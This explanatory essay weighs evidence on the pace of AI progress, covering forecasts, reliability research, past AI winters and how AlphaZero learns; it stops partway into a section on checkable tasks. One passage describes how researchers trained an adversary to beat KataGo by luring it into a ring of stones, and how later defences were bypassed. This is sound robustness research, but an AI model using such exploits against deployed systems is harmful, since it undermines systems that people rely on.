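# Whether AI progress is as fast as its champions claim

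## What the two sides claim and what "fast" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do things people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, translating a letter or reading an X-ray. People have argued about how fast the field is moving for most of its history. Champions of AI think its systems are improving fast enough to transform work and science within a few years. Sceptics think the champions wrongly assume that systems that do well in tests will do as well in practice, or underestimate how long the world takes to change.

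Between 2017 and 2019, the champions' favourite example was AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Sceptics replied that earlier AI booms had ended in disappointment and that few firms were making money from the technology. The self-driving cars that executives had promised were late, and programs that diagnosed disease well in the laboratory were less reliable in hospitals.

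The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave an engineering reason for such delays in an early essay, *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* Machine learning had mostly been used to place advertisements and recommend products, where a wrong guess does little harm. Engineers in those fields got used to calling a problem solved once a system scored well on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In a car or a hospital, a single failure can be a catastrophe, and "the last 10% is 90% of the effort" because engineers have to handle odd cases that nobody foresaw.

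AlphaZero was built around a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that turns an input (a board position) into an output (a judgement about the next move). Training is the process of setting those numbers. AlphaZero used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error that makes actions more likely when they earn a reward, in this case a win. Training requires compute, which means both the amount of calculation and the chips that perform it.

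The models in today's dispute mostly work with language. Developers train them to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make them better at particular jobs such as programming. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time.

### The positions in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made the most detailed case for fast progress. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger effect over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that equals people at all tasks), though their median dates were somewhat later.

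The group has since become more confident. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasters are "champions" only in the sense that they argue such a system is close. They want an industry-wide pause because they think companies are not on track to make it safe.

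*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) draws on a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that models at the AI company Anthropic had lately been improving about twice as fast as in the year before, and that AI's help with the research probably explains most of the current speed-up. Cotra, who works at METR but is giving her own opinion, writes that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls a "naive" extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

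The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits this outlook into three claims:

- Imminent recursive self-improvement: within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and the feedback will greatly speed up progress.
- Imminent superintelligence: the process will quickly produce systems far more capable than the ablest people at virtually every mental task.
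- Imminent transformation: society will change radically very soon afterwards, whereas electricity and the internet took decades.

Each claim builds on the one before it, and any of them could fail even if the earlier ones hold. AI could take over most AI research and still run short of compute for experiments. A superintelligent system could exist for years while hospitals, courts and building sites went on much as before. Williams leans towards scepticism, but he thinks the best sceptical arguments cast doubt only on the speed and scale of the change, not its direction.

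The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) that profits remain elusive, that language models are still unreliable, and that they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions investors are putting in. He admits that the high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) disputes the evidence that AI will soon improve itself. He compares popular charts of how long a task AI can complete with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how AI performs in their own research. At an 80% success rate, task lengths estimated in the style of the charts were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam still calls AI's actual capabilities impressive.

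Narayanan and Kapoor fit the sceptics' side least comfortably. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they count even electricity and the internet as "normal", so the label allows for enormous change. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan told a conference of AI researchers in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). But they reject the champions' timetable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society changes. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. Narayanan says the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern.

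### Four speeds

Some of these people contradict each other less than they appear to, because "fast" can describe at least four things. Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time under test conditions. Reliability is how often it succeeds at a task it is able to do, including under unusual conditions. Deployment is regular use by people or firms outside a test. Economic effect is what that use does to output, profits, productivity and jobs.

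An AI agent can be capable of a task without being reliable at it. An agent that solves a task in 60% of independent attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so the task is within its capability. But it has only about an 8% chance of succeeding all five times. A mathematician who needs one valid proof can discard the failed attempts, but a bank processing five payments needs every one to succeed.

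Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the gap between capability and reliability on 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, deliberately made tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were. Accuracy rose a good deal over those 24 months, but the combined reliability score rose only a little. It improved moderately in simulated customer service and hardly at all on a benchmark of web research and file handling. The size of the lag is uncertain because the study used only two benchmarks, and the customer-service one had only 26 usable tasks. The results are still decent evidence that reliability does not automatically improve with capability.

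AI tools can come into wide use before they are reliable. Programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants that still made many mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this adoption to the fact that a person reviews the output before it takes effect. They say an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Economic effects can come last. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of drug discovery, which AI may well speed up, although clinical trials still take years.

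So the AI Futures Project could be right that capability is advancing quickly while Marcus is right that profits are hard to find. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about how AI is spreading through hospitals and law firms, and Cotra could also be right about what is happening inside Anthropic. But the distinction does not settle the whole dispute. Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman AI researcher as one that can do the messy daily work of a laboratory well enough to replace the staff. Naam's figures concern that kind of work, and if they are representative, the forecast for 2027 is doubtful even by that definition.

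### What a doubling time implies

Champions usually state the speed of capability as a doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is d months, the quantity grows each year by

yearly factor = 2^(12/d)

With d = 7 the factor is about 3.3, and with d = 4 it is exactly 8. After three years, the quantity has grown about 35-fold with d = 7 and 512-fold with d = 4.

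In this dispute, progress is usually measured by the time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that a model completes with a stated probability. Williams reports that for certain software tasks the 50% horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that two of them shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. These changes raise the horizon's estimated growth from a factor of 4.5 per year to 8 and 6.3 respectively. Going from one-hour tasks to forty-hour tasks, a working week, takes a little over five doublings, which is about three years at seven months each and under two years at four.

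The formula does not show whether the trend will last, and the factor applies only to the quantity on the chart. The length of programming tasks at 50% success can rise eightfold while the length at 80% success, or on untidy work, rises much less. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than one would predict from the charts.

### How errors compound

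Even a small error rate per step makes a long task likely to fail. Suppose a task has N steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing is then p^N. At 99% per step, an agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which uses this formula as a baseline, notes that the chance falls below one half at 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, the agent completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time, and the chance doesn't fall below one half until 693 steps. Skeptics can point out that an agent that looks nearly finished at 99% per step fails most long jobs, while champions can point out that a gain of less than one percentage point per step lets it complete jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success.

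The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to time in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human-equivalent work, its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, called the half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about 19 minutes or less, and 99% only on tasks of about 52 seconds or less. Ord thought the model's good fit to the data suggested that agents of the time were not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

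Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he accepts that the chance of failure probably falls as a task proceeds. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that time-horizon curves cannot settle whether it does, because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate. Among short tasks, the hard ones account for most of the failures. At greater lengths, the agent already fails nearly all the hard ones, so the curve flattens, just as it would if the agent became less likely to fail as it worked. Zhao also ran four experiments in which two models did the same problem at two lengths. When the job was twice as long, accuracy fell even on the opening steps that both versions shared. This means p can depend on N, which the simple formula doesn't account for.

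The formula also leaves out the possibility that agents correct their errors. Wang and colleagues work through a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. Without repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of correcting the error, about six in ten survive. These numbers are illustrative. The real data come from 95 failed runs that an AI annotator read in full. In 72% of them, there was evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failures, it doesn't show how often agents catch their mistakes and go on to succeed.

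Another remedy is to attempt each step several times and take the majority answer. With three independent attempts, a step's success rate rises from 99% to 99.97%, and 100 such steps all succeed about 97% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that used voting on a puzzle with 20 disks. It sampled answers for each step until one won the vote, and finished more than a million steps without an error. The number of undecided steps shrank exponentially after the first three rounds of voting, so the remaining ones added little to the total sampling.

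A puzzle suits this method unusually well because every step is small and has an answer that the votes can settle on. Copies of a model that share a blind spot will vote for the same wrong answer, and it is much harder to hold a useful vote on whether a research idea is promising. Error correction therefore probably extends capability most on checkable tasks, whose results a machine can quickly mark right or wrong.

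Readers therefore need to know what each piece of evidence about the pace of AI measures and which of the four speeds it bears on. A win at Go or a computer-verified proof measures capability on checkable tasks. Benchmark trends also mostly measure capability, though they give some information about reliability when the threshold is 80% success instead of 50%. Trials on real work test whether AI remains capable and reliable in untidy conditions, and AI companies' internal records can do the same for AI research. Data from roads and hospitals bear on reliability and deployment, while company accounts and productivity statistics bear on economic effect. The history of past booms and the scores of old forecasts are different, because they measure how well people have extrapolated any of these speeds.

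## Past AI booms and what they predict

Researchers usually count two AI winters, periods in which funding and interest fell because the technology had disappointed people. The first was in the 1970s and the second began in the late 1980s. Sceptics often cite them as a reason to distrust today's forecasts. How strongly they support that view depends on what people promised each time and what went wrong.

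### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

On 7 January 1954, in New York, an IBM computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), describes a glossary of 250 Russian words with numbered tags, and six rules that referred to the tags. Russian puts the words for "major general" in the opposite order, so the linguists tagged the first Russian word 21 and the second 110. When the computer reached a 110, it checked for an earlier 21, and if it found one, it printed the pair in reverse.

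Leon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the project, admitted that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out. But he predicted that electronic translation in important fields might be a reality "five, perhaps three years hence". He thought a hundred rules might be enough to translate scientific writing in general.

The US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation paid for about a decade of machine translation research, then asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review it. In *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that "none is in immediate prospect". After eight years, the Georgetown team still needed people to correct the output, which made the process slightly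 slower and more expensive than ordinary translation. In a test with physics papers, readers of raw machine output were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than readers of human translations.

The committee printed some of the 1954 sentences next to the new output. The old ones were easier to read, and the committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison unfair, because the 1954 system handled only a small set of chosen sentences while later systems faced unprepared text. He has a point that it was unfair to the later engineers, but that difference is also why the 1954 demonstration misled people. The linguists had settled on six rules, written their own Russian sentences, and then tagged the glossary so that the rules would translate those sentences correctly.

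ALPAC's case was partly economic, since the government already had more translators than it could use. US funding for machine translation mostly stopped for about twenty years. The committee estimated that about $20 million had already been spent, though Hutchins thinks the figure for translation research was nearer $12–13 million.

### Simon, Minsky and the Lighthill report

The best-known early forecasts come from Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, a lecture that Herbert Simon gave in November 1957. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*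 (2020) quotes all four predictions. The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. AI has since proved important theorems too. In a 1998 email, which appears in Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

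In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". The mathematician I.J. Good had already predicted an "explosion" of recursive self-improvement, and in 1962 he guessed it would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

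Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources on behalf of the funder Open Philanthropy and found that popular accounts exaggerate some of the hype. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser also defends Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", because Simon added that people would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage. This defence is only partly convincing, because Simon's caveat limits which jobs it would be profitable to automate and doesn't weaken his bold claim about what machines would be technically able to do.

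Not everyone in the field agreed with these men. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reproduces, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

That same year, Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. His two-month review, the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), attributes much of the disappointment to the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. If a program has ten options at every step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. Lighthill found that programs overcame this only when people had built in a lot of knowledge about the particular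 problem.

He also made an early version of the argument from past hype. Respected scientists had written to him predicting all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s and machines cleverer than people by 2000. He suggested comparing such forecasts with the record of earlier ones, and he was right to doubt them. He was less good at judging what was feasible, and thought computer recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach", though it has now been routine for years.

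John McCarthy, another of the field's founders, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill had left out AI's main scientific aim, the study of problem solving for its own sake. But he conceded that the inventors of some general problem-solving schemes had published predictions with dates and had been wrong.

British academics lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, but whether there was a wider AI winter is disputed. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No "First AI Winter"* (Communications of the ACM), points out that membership of the main American interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. He thinks a few elite laboratories suffered because Congress had restricted military funding of research, and that their members later wrote the memoirs. But membership measures interest in AI, which can grow even while laboratories are short of money.

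### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

In the 1970s many researchers gave up on general reasoning and tried to capture specialists' knowledge instead. An expert system consisted of a few hundred or more if-then rules and a program that applied them. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed a specialist, wrote rules, ran test cases and went back to the specialist whenever the system got one wrong. The showpiece was XCON, which worked out the configuration of computers ordered from the manufacturer DEC. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* that XCON started with 480 rules. According to his account, DEC said XCON and a related system saved it over $40 million a year.

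Governments joined in. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Edward Feigenbaum, the leading advocate of expert systems, warned Americans that they would lose the computer industry to Japan without massive public investment. The US military started a programme in 1983, with self-driving vehicles as a test case, and Britain and Europe launched others. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

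In a 1984 magazine article, the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth forecast that AI would soon take over the work of lawyers, doctors and financial experts. John Horgan, who had edited the article, asked him in 1998 how the prediction had held up. Horgan writes in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* that Hayes-Roth admitted AI had fallen short.

Some insiders warned of a crash before it happened. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the autonomous vehicles failed, the Japanese project produced nothing, the start-ups went out of business, and researchers renamed their work to get grants. By the end of the decade, much of this was happening. The US military dropped its autonomous vehicle project at the end of 1987, and cheaper desktop computers destroyed the market for the specialised machines that ran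 AI software.

Expert systems failed in a different way from machine translation. XCON worked, but the rules in such systems went out of date, so companies that had bought software to replace experts had to hire new ones to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its systems, which few other firms could afford. The systems were capable within a narrow field, but keeping them reliable and in regular use cost too much.

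### What studies of old forecasts found

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for patterns in 257 predictions that two researchers had collected from the literature since 1950. Ninety-five gave a date for AI with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. He and Sotala compared the predictions of experts in relevant fields with those of journalists, writers and amateurs.

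The experts' predictions often differed by fifty years and were hard to distinguish from those of non-experts. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which is weak support for a rival theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala were not surprised that expertise made so little difference, because experts judge best when they quickly find out whether they were right, and people who forecast human-level AI almost never do.

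The study is better evidence that forecasters disagreed than that they were wrong. Most of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2012, so nobody could check them yet. Muehlhauser also found that 46 of 65 individual forecasts from a version of this collection came from just three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one man's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who collected the forecasts had ties to the futurist circle, and much of their data came from secondary sources that often didn't match the originals. Muehlhauser concluded that the patterns can't support strong claims about how AI forecasts go wrong.

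Experts may do better on narrower questions. Levermore (2023) checked a 2016 survey against later events and found slight evidence that experts could tell which areas would advance fastest. The AI Futures Project's current forecast also doesn't fit the old habit of predicting AI in twenty years. Its date of 2027 may well be wrong, but it can be checked soon.

### The argument from past hype

Sceptics argue that earlier AI booms ended in disappointment and this one resembles them, so it will probably end the same way. This argument now has a track record. Lighthill made it in 1972 and was right. In 2018, Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* reported that some scientists were convinced another winter was coming, largely because self-driving cars were running late. Two years later, Horgan reported a similar warning from Gary Marcus. Neither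 article gave a date for the winter, but the boom has grown enormously since.

One weakness is the number of cases. A standard formula for reasoning from a short record, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the chance that the next case fails as

chance of failure = (past failures + 1) / (past cases + 2)

With three failures in three past booms, the formula gives an 80% chance of another failure. If Haigh is right that the 1970s had no general winter, one could count two failures in two booms, which gives 75%. Muehlhauser argues that the enthusiasm of the 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial products, and he knows of only three published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. So if we count only booms in which leading researchers expected human-level AI soon, there is one past case, and the formula gives 67%.

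The answer also depends heavily on which technologies are counted. Haigh notes that people made equally extravagant promises about computer graphics and databases, and that engineers eventually surpassed them. The relational database especially resembles the expert system. Both began as bold academic ideas, won their inventors Turing Awards and reached the market through start-ups with university ties. The expert system market collapsed, while the relational database market produced Oracle. Adding graphics and databases to the three failures brings the formula's result to 57%. None of these percentages is very reliable, because the rule treats every boom as equally relevant.

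Sceptics can make a better argument from why the booms failed than from how many there were. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers repeatedly took success on a small, prepared problem as the first step towards solving the general one. The next example after translation was SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's 1971 program that could discuss a simulated table of toy blocks in fluent English. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program was never robust, even within that simulation.

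The people who judged AI correctly in the 1960s reasoned this way because there had been no AI winter to cite. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that tasks such as pattern recognition might need a different type of computer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the methods of the day in detail in 1965, and Muehlhauser finds his criticisms largely correct. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who later chaired ALPAC, told McCarthy at a public discussion that he was "not at all converted" by his optimism. Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed the hype after 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after 40.

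### What is different now

Champions reply that today's boom differs from earlier ones, first because AI companies now have large revenues. Early AI researchers had little to sell and depended on a few government sponsors. But expert systems also brought in revenue, and their market still collapsed when customers discovered how much the systems cost to run. Sales can also reflect buyers' hopes. Haigh argues in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, that the label "artificial intelligence" primes customers to credit language models with abilities they lack. Revenue is therefore good evidence of demand, but renewals and profits would be better evidence that the products work.

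A stronger reply is that today's models are more general. DEC's engineers had to write XCON's rules by hand, and those rules were useless for diagnosing an infection. A single language model can translate, write software and answer medical questions, and it learned most of what it knows from data. This removes much of the difficulty that Lighthill identified. Sceptics can answer that researchers in the 1950s also believed they had found general methods. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, Narayanan and Kapoor criticised a modern form of this belief, the "dogma" that a new kind of problem needs only new training examples. But the old methods failed on anything beyond toy problems, while today's models are useful across many fields. Sceptics now struggle to argue that AI is narrow, so their case rests more on reliability.

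Champions also have measurements, whereas many early forecasters simply guessed, as Good acknowledged. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A smartphone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times as fast as that machine. Today's forecasters can extend trends in what models do, but sceptics reply that a trend is a safe guide only while the same kind of work keeps producing it. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which is steady effort and fairly predictable, from "insight", which isn't. Several old forecasts assumed that human-level AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's processing power, without showing that no new ideas were needed. Trends in task performance are better evidence than trends in hardware, but the tasks still have to resemble the work in question, and Dostert's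 sentences did not.

Champions can also point to the sceptics' past mistakes. For decades, critics repeatedly underestimated what neural networks, the learning systems behind today's models, would be able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in 2022 that researchers who proved sceptics wrong before won't necessarily be right next time. The old obstacles were technical. Researchers had too little data and computing power, but both became plentiful. Many of the new obstacles are partly social. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a team of data scientists in car finance who struggled even to define what their model should predict.

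That objection is sound, and it applies equally to the sceptics, whose reasons for being right about expert systems may have nothing to do with language models. Models have solved many technical problems since 2022, especially in programming and mathematics, so the distinction is now more useful for understanding deployment than capability.

### Research carried on through the winters

Research can continue after money and attention fall. ALPAC itself wanted the government to spend $2.5–3 million a year on the computational study of language. Translation projects continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. In *Machine Translation*, Hutchins writes that a revival with new methods came in the 1980s, as did the first operational systems of that wave.

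The second winter was even more productive than the first. Deep Blue's victory came in the middle of what Haigh describes as a two-decade slump. The US military programme had mostly disappointed, but its speech recognition work had progressed well, and its vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon University laid foundations for later self-driving cars. Most important, researchers kept working on neural networks under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a 1986 paper in *Nature* contained almost all the core technical ideas that make deep learning work. Haigh thinks the loss of faith in the dominant approach helped because it made room for others.

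If investors in AI lost their money tomorrow, that wouldn't mean the technology had stopped improving. But a crash could slow research more than the last one did. A professor in 1990 could study neural networks on an ordinary university budget, while training a frontier model now requires enormous spending on chips and electricity, and much of that money comes from investors who expect a return.

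## Self-play, from board games to mathematical proofs

Lighthill concluded in the 1970s that a program could escape the combinatorial explosion only if people had given it a lot of knowledge about the particular problem. DeepMind's game programs looked like a counterexample. They relied on self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which a system produces its own training data by playing against itself or setting itself problems.

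AlphaGo, which learned partly from records of human games, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had thought even grandmaster level was at least ten years away. AlphaZero followed at the end of 2017 and learned chess, shogi and Go with the same algorithm, using no human games.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the network as

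(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position on the board, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network. The output p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The output v is a number that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, where −1 is a loss, 0 is a draw and +1 is a win.

The search uses these outputs to look ahead. It follows one line of play at a time from the current position, favoring moves that have a high probability under p, that it has rarely tried, and that have led to positions with a high v. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the result to its averages for the moves that led there. After many lines, the search has visited the promising moves far more often than the rest. Each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a new list, π. Because π draws on the search, it is usually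 a better guide than p.

Training starts with random values of θ, so the first games are nonsense. The program plays both sides, choosing each move from π, until the rules produce a result z, which is again −1, 0 or +1. Then it adjusts θ to reduce a quantity called the loss, l, on positions from these games:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network predicts v = 0.2 and the player wins, the term is 0.64.

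The term −π · log p measures how far the network's move probabilities, p, are from the search's, π. It is calculated by multiplying each move's probability in π by the logarithm of its probability in p, adding the products and reversing the sign. If the search gave three moves 70%, 20% and 10%, while the network gave them 40%, 40% and 20%, the term would be 0.99. If the network had matched the search exactly, the term would be 0.80, the lowest possible value for that π.

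In the last term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in θ, and the constant c sets the size of the penalty for large numbers. This penalty makes the network less likely to fit chance features of particular games.

The program then plays more games with the adjusted network. It keeps improving because the network plays somewhat better with search than without it, training makes the network imitate the moves chosen with search, and the next search starts from the improved network. The results z provide a check that doesn't depend on the network's predictions, since the rules of chess determine who won.

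### The matches against Stockfish

Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game. They used 5,000 of Google's custom AI chips to generate self-play games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. In test games at one second per move, AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after 4 hours of training. It overtook the champion shogi program Elmo in under 2 hours, and after 8 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

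The fully trained program then played 100 games against each opponent at one minute per move. It won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish, and won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo. It examined only 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

The figure of 4 hours became famous, but it depends on the number of chips:

5,000 chips × 4 hours = 20,000 chip-hours

20,000 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 2.3 chip-years

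A single chip would have needed about 2.3 years to generate the same games. The 4 hours also exclude years of work on AlphaGo, including search settings that DeepMind had tuned for Go and reused. But 2.3 chip-years is not much for a large company, and many chips can run at once, while a chess player has to study one year after another. The 4 hours understate the work involved but accurately measure how long a well-equipped laboratory had to wait.

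Chess programmers objected that Stockfish had played with a handicap. Its 64 parallel threads shared only one gigabyte of memory for positions they had already analysed. The fixed minute per move stopped it from spending longer on critical positions, and it had no library of openings.

DeepMind answered with a larger match, published in *Science* in December 2018. This time Stockfish had 44 processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory, and three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero was still clearly the stronger player, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 64% in 2017 and 57% in 2018. Those scores correspond to leads of about 100 and about 52 points on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess. The smaller lead supports the critics' complaint about the 2017 settings, but slower games also produce more draws, so the settings may not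 explain the whole difference.

### From three games to everything else

Plaat writes that after AlphaGo's wins, lecture audiences wanted to know whether computers had finally become intelligent, and founders started many new companies. AlphaZero strengthened the case for rapid general progress. One algorithm mastered three games with hardly any changes, so the method seemed general. It learned without human examples, so human skill no longer seemed to limit it. Its speed depended mainly on chips, which money can buy. If engineers could turn other problems into games, a machine might surpass human experts at those problems within days too.

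Gary Marcus attacked the premise that AlphaZero had started from nothing. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes thinking as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing the world, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be minimal. But DeepMind's programmers supplied the rules, the layout of the board and the whole tree search. They also used a network that treats a pattern much the same way wherever it occurs on the board, which suits Go very well.

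Marcus compared this with an earlier DeepMind program for Atari video games, which started with only the pixels, the score and the joystick moves. He guessed that DeepMind had tried that program on Go and kept quiet about its failure. He concluded that the success showed "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

Marcus was right that AlphaZero was not a blank slate, but some of what he listed turned out to be unnecessary. In 2019 DeepMind announced MuZero, which matched AlphaZero at all three games even though its search used learned predictions of the consequences of moves instead of the rules. Marcus also complained that the programs needed retraining to play on a board of a different size, but KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by self-play, handles many sizes. Engineers have therefore had to build in less over time, which supports the champions' case, but they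 still build in some things, including the tree search.

A more lasting limitation is that board games are closed worlds. The rules define every legal move, a computer can simulate every consequence exactly, and nobody disputes the result. A program can also practice on a huge scale without harming anyone. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps with 4,096 positions in each, or about 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats. A company training a program to run a hospital ward would have no perfect simulator of patients, and letting the program learn by trial and error on real patients could kill many of them.

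### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Self-play left weaknesses even in Go, a game with fixed rules. In 2022 a team led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat it. Its most effective strategy was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo usually failed to defend the ring until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

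KataGo had learned mainly from games between strong versions of itself, which rarely build rings like that. Its developers added examples of the attack to its training. But when researchers tested several defences in 2024, newly trained opponents found ways around all of them.

KataGo is far better at Go than any person in ordinary play, so these results do not undermine the claim about capability. They show that a system can be superhuman on average and still fail in ways that a child could exploit once someone had explained how. Such failures matter much more in a system that people have a reason to attack than in a friendly game.

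### Language models need something to mark their work

To use AlphaZero's method on a language model, developers need a substitute for z, the result of the game. Checkable tasks provide one. The model produces several attempts at a problem, software marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The software can run tests on code, compare the final number in a mathematics problem with the known answer, or check a whole proof.

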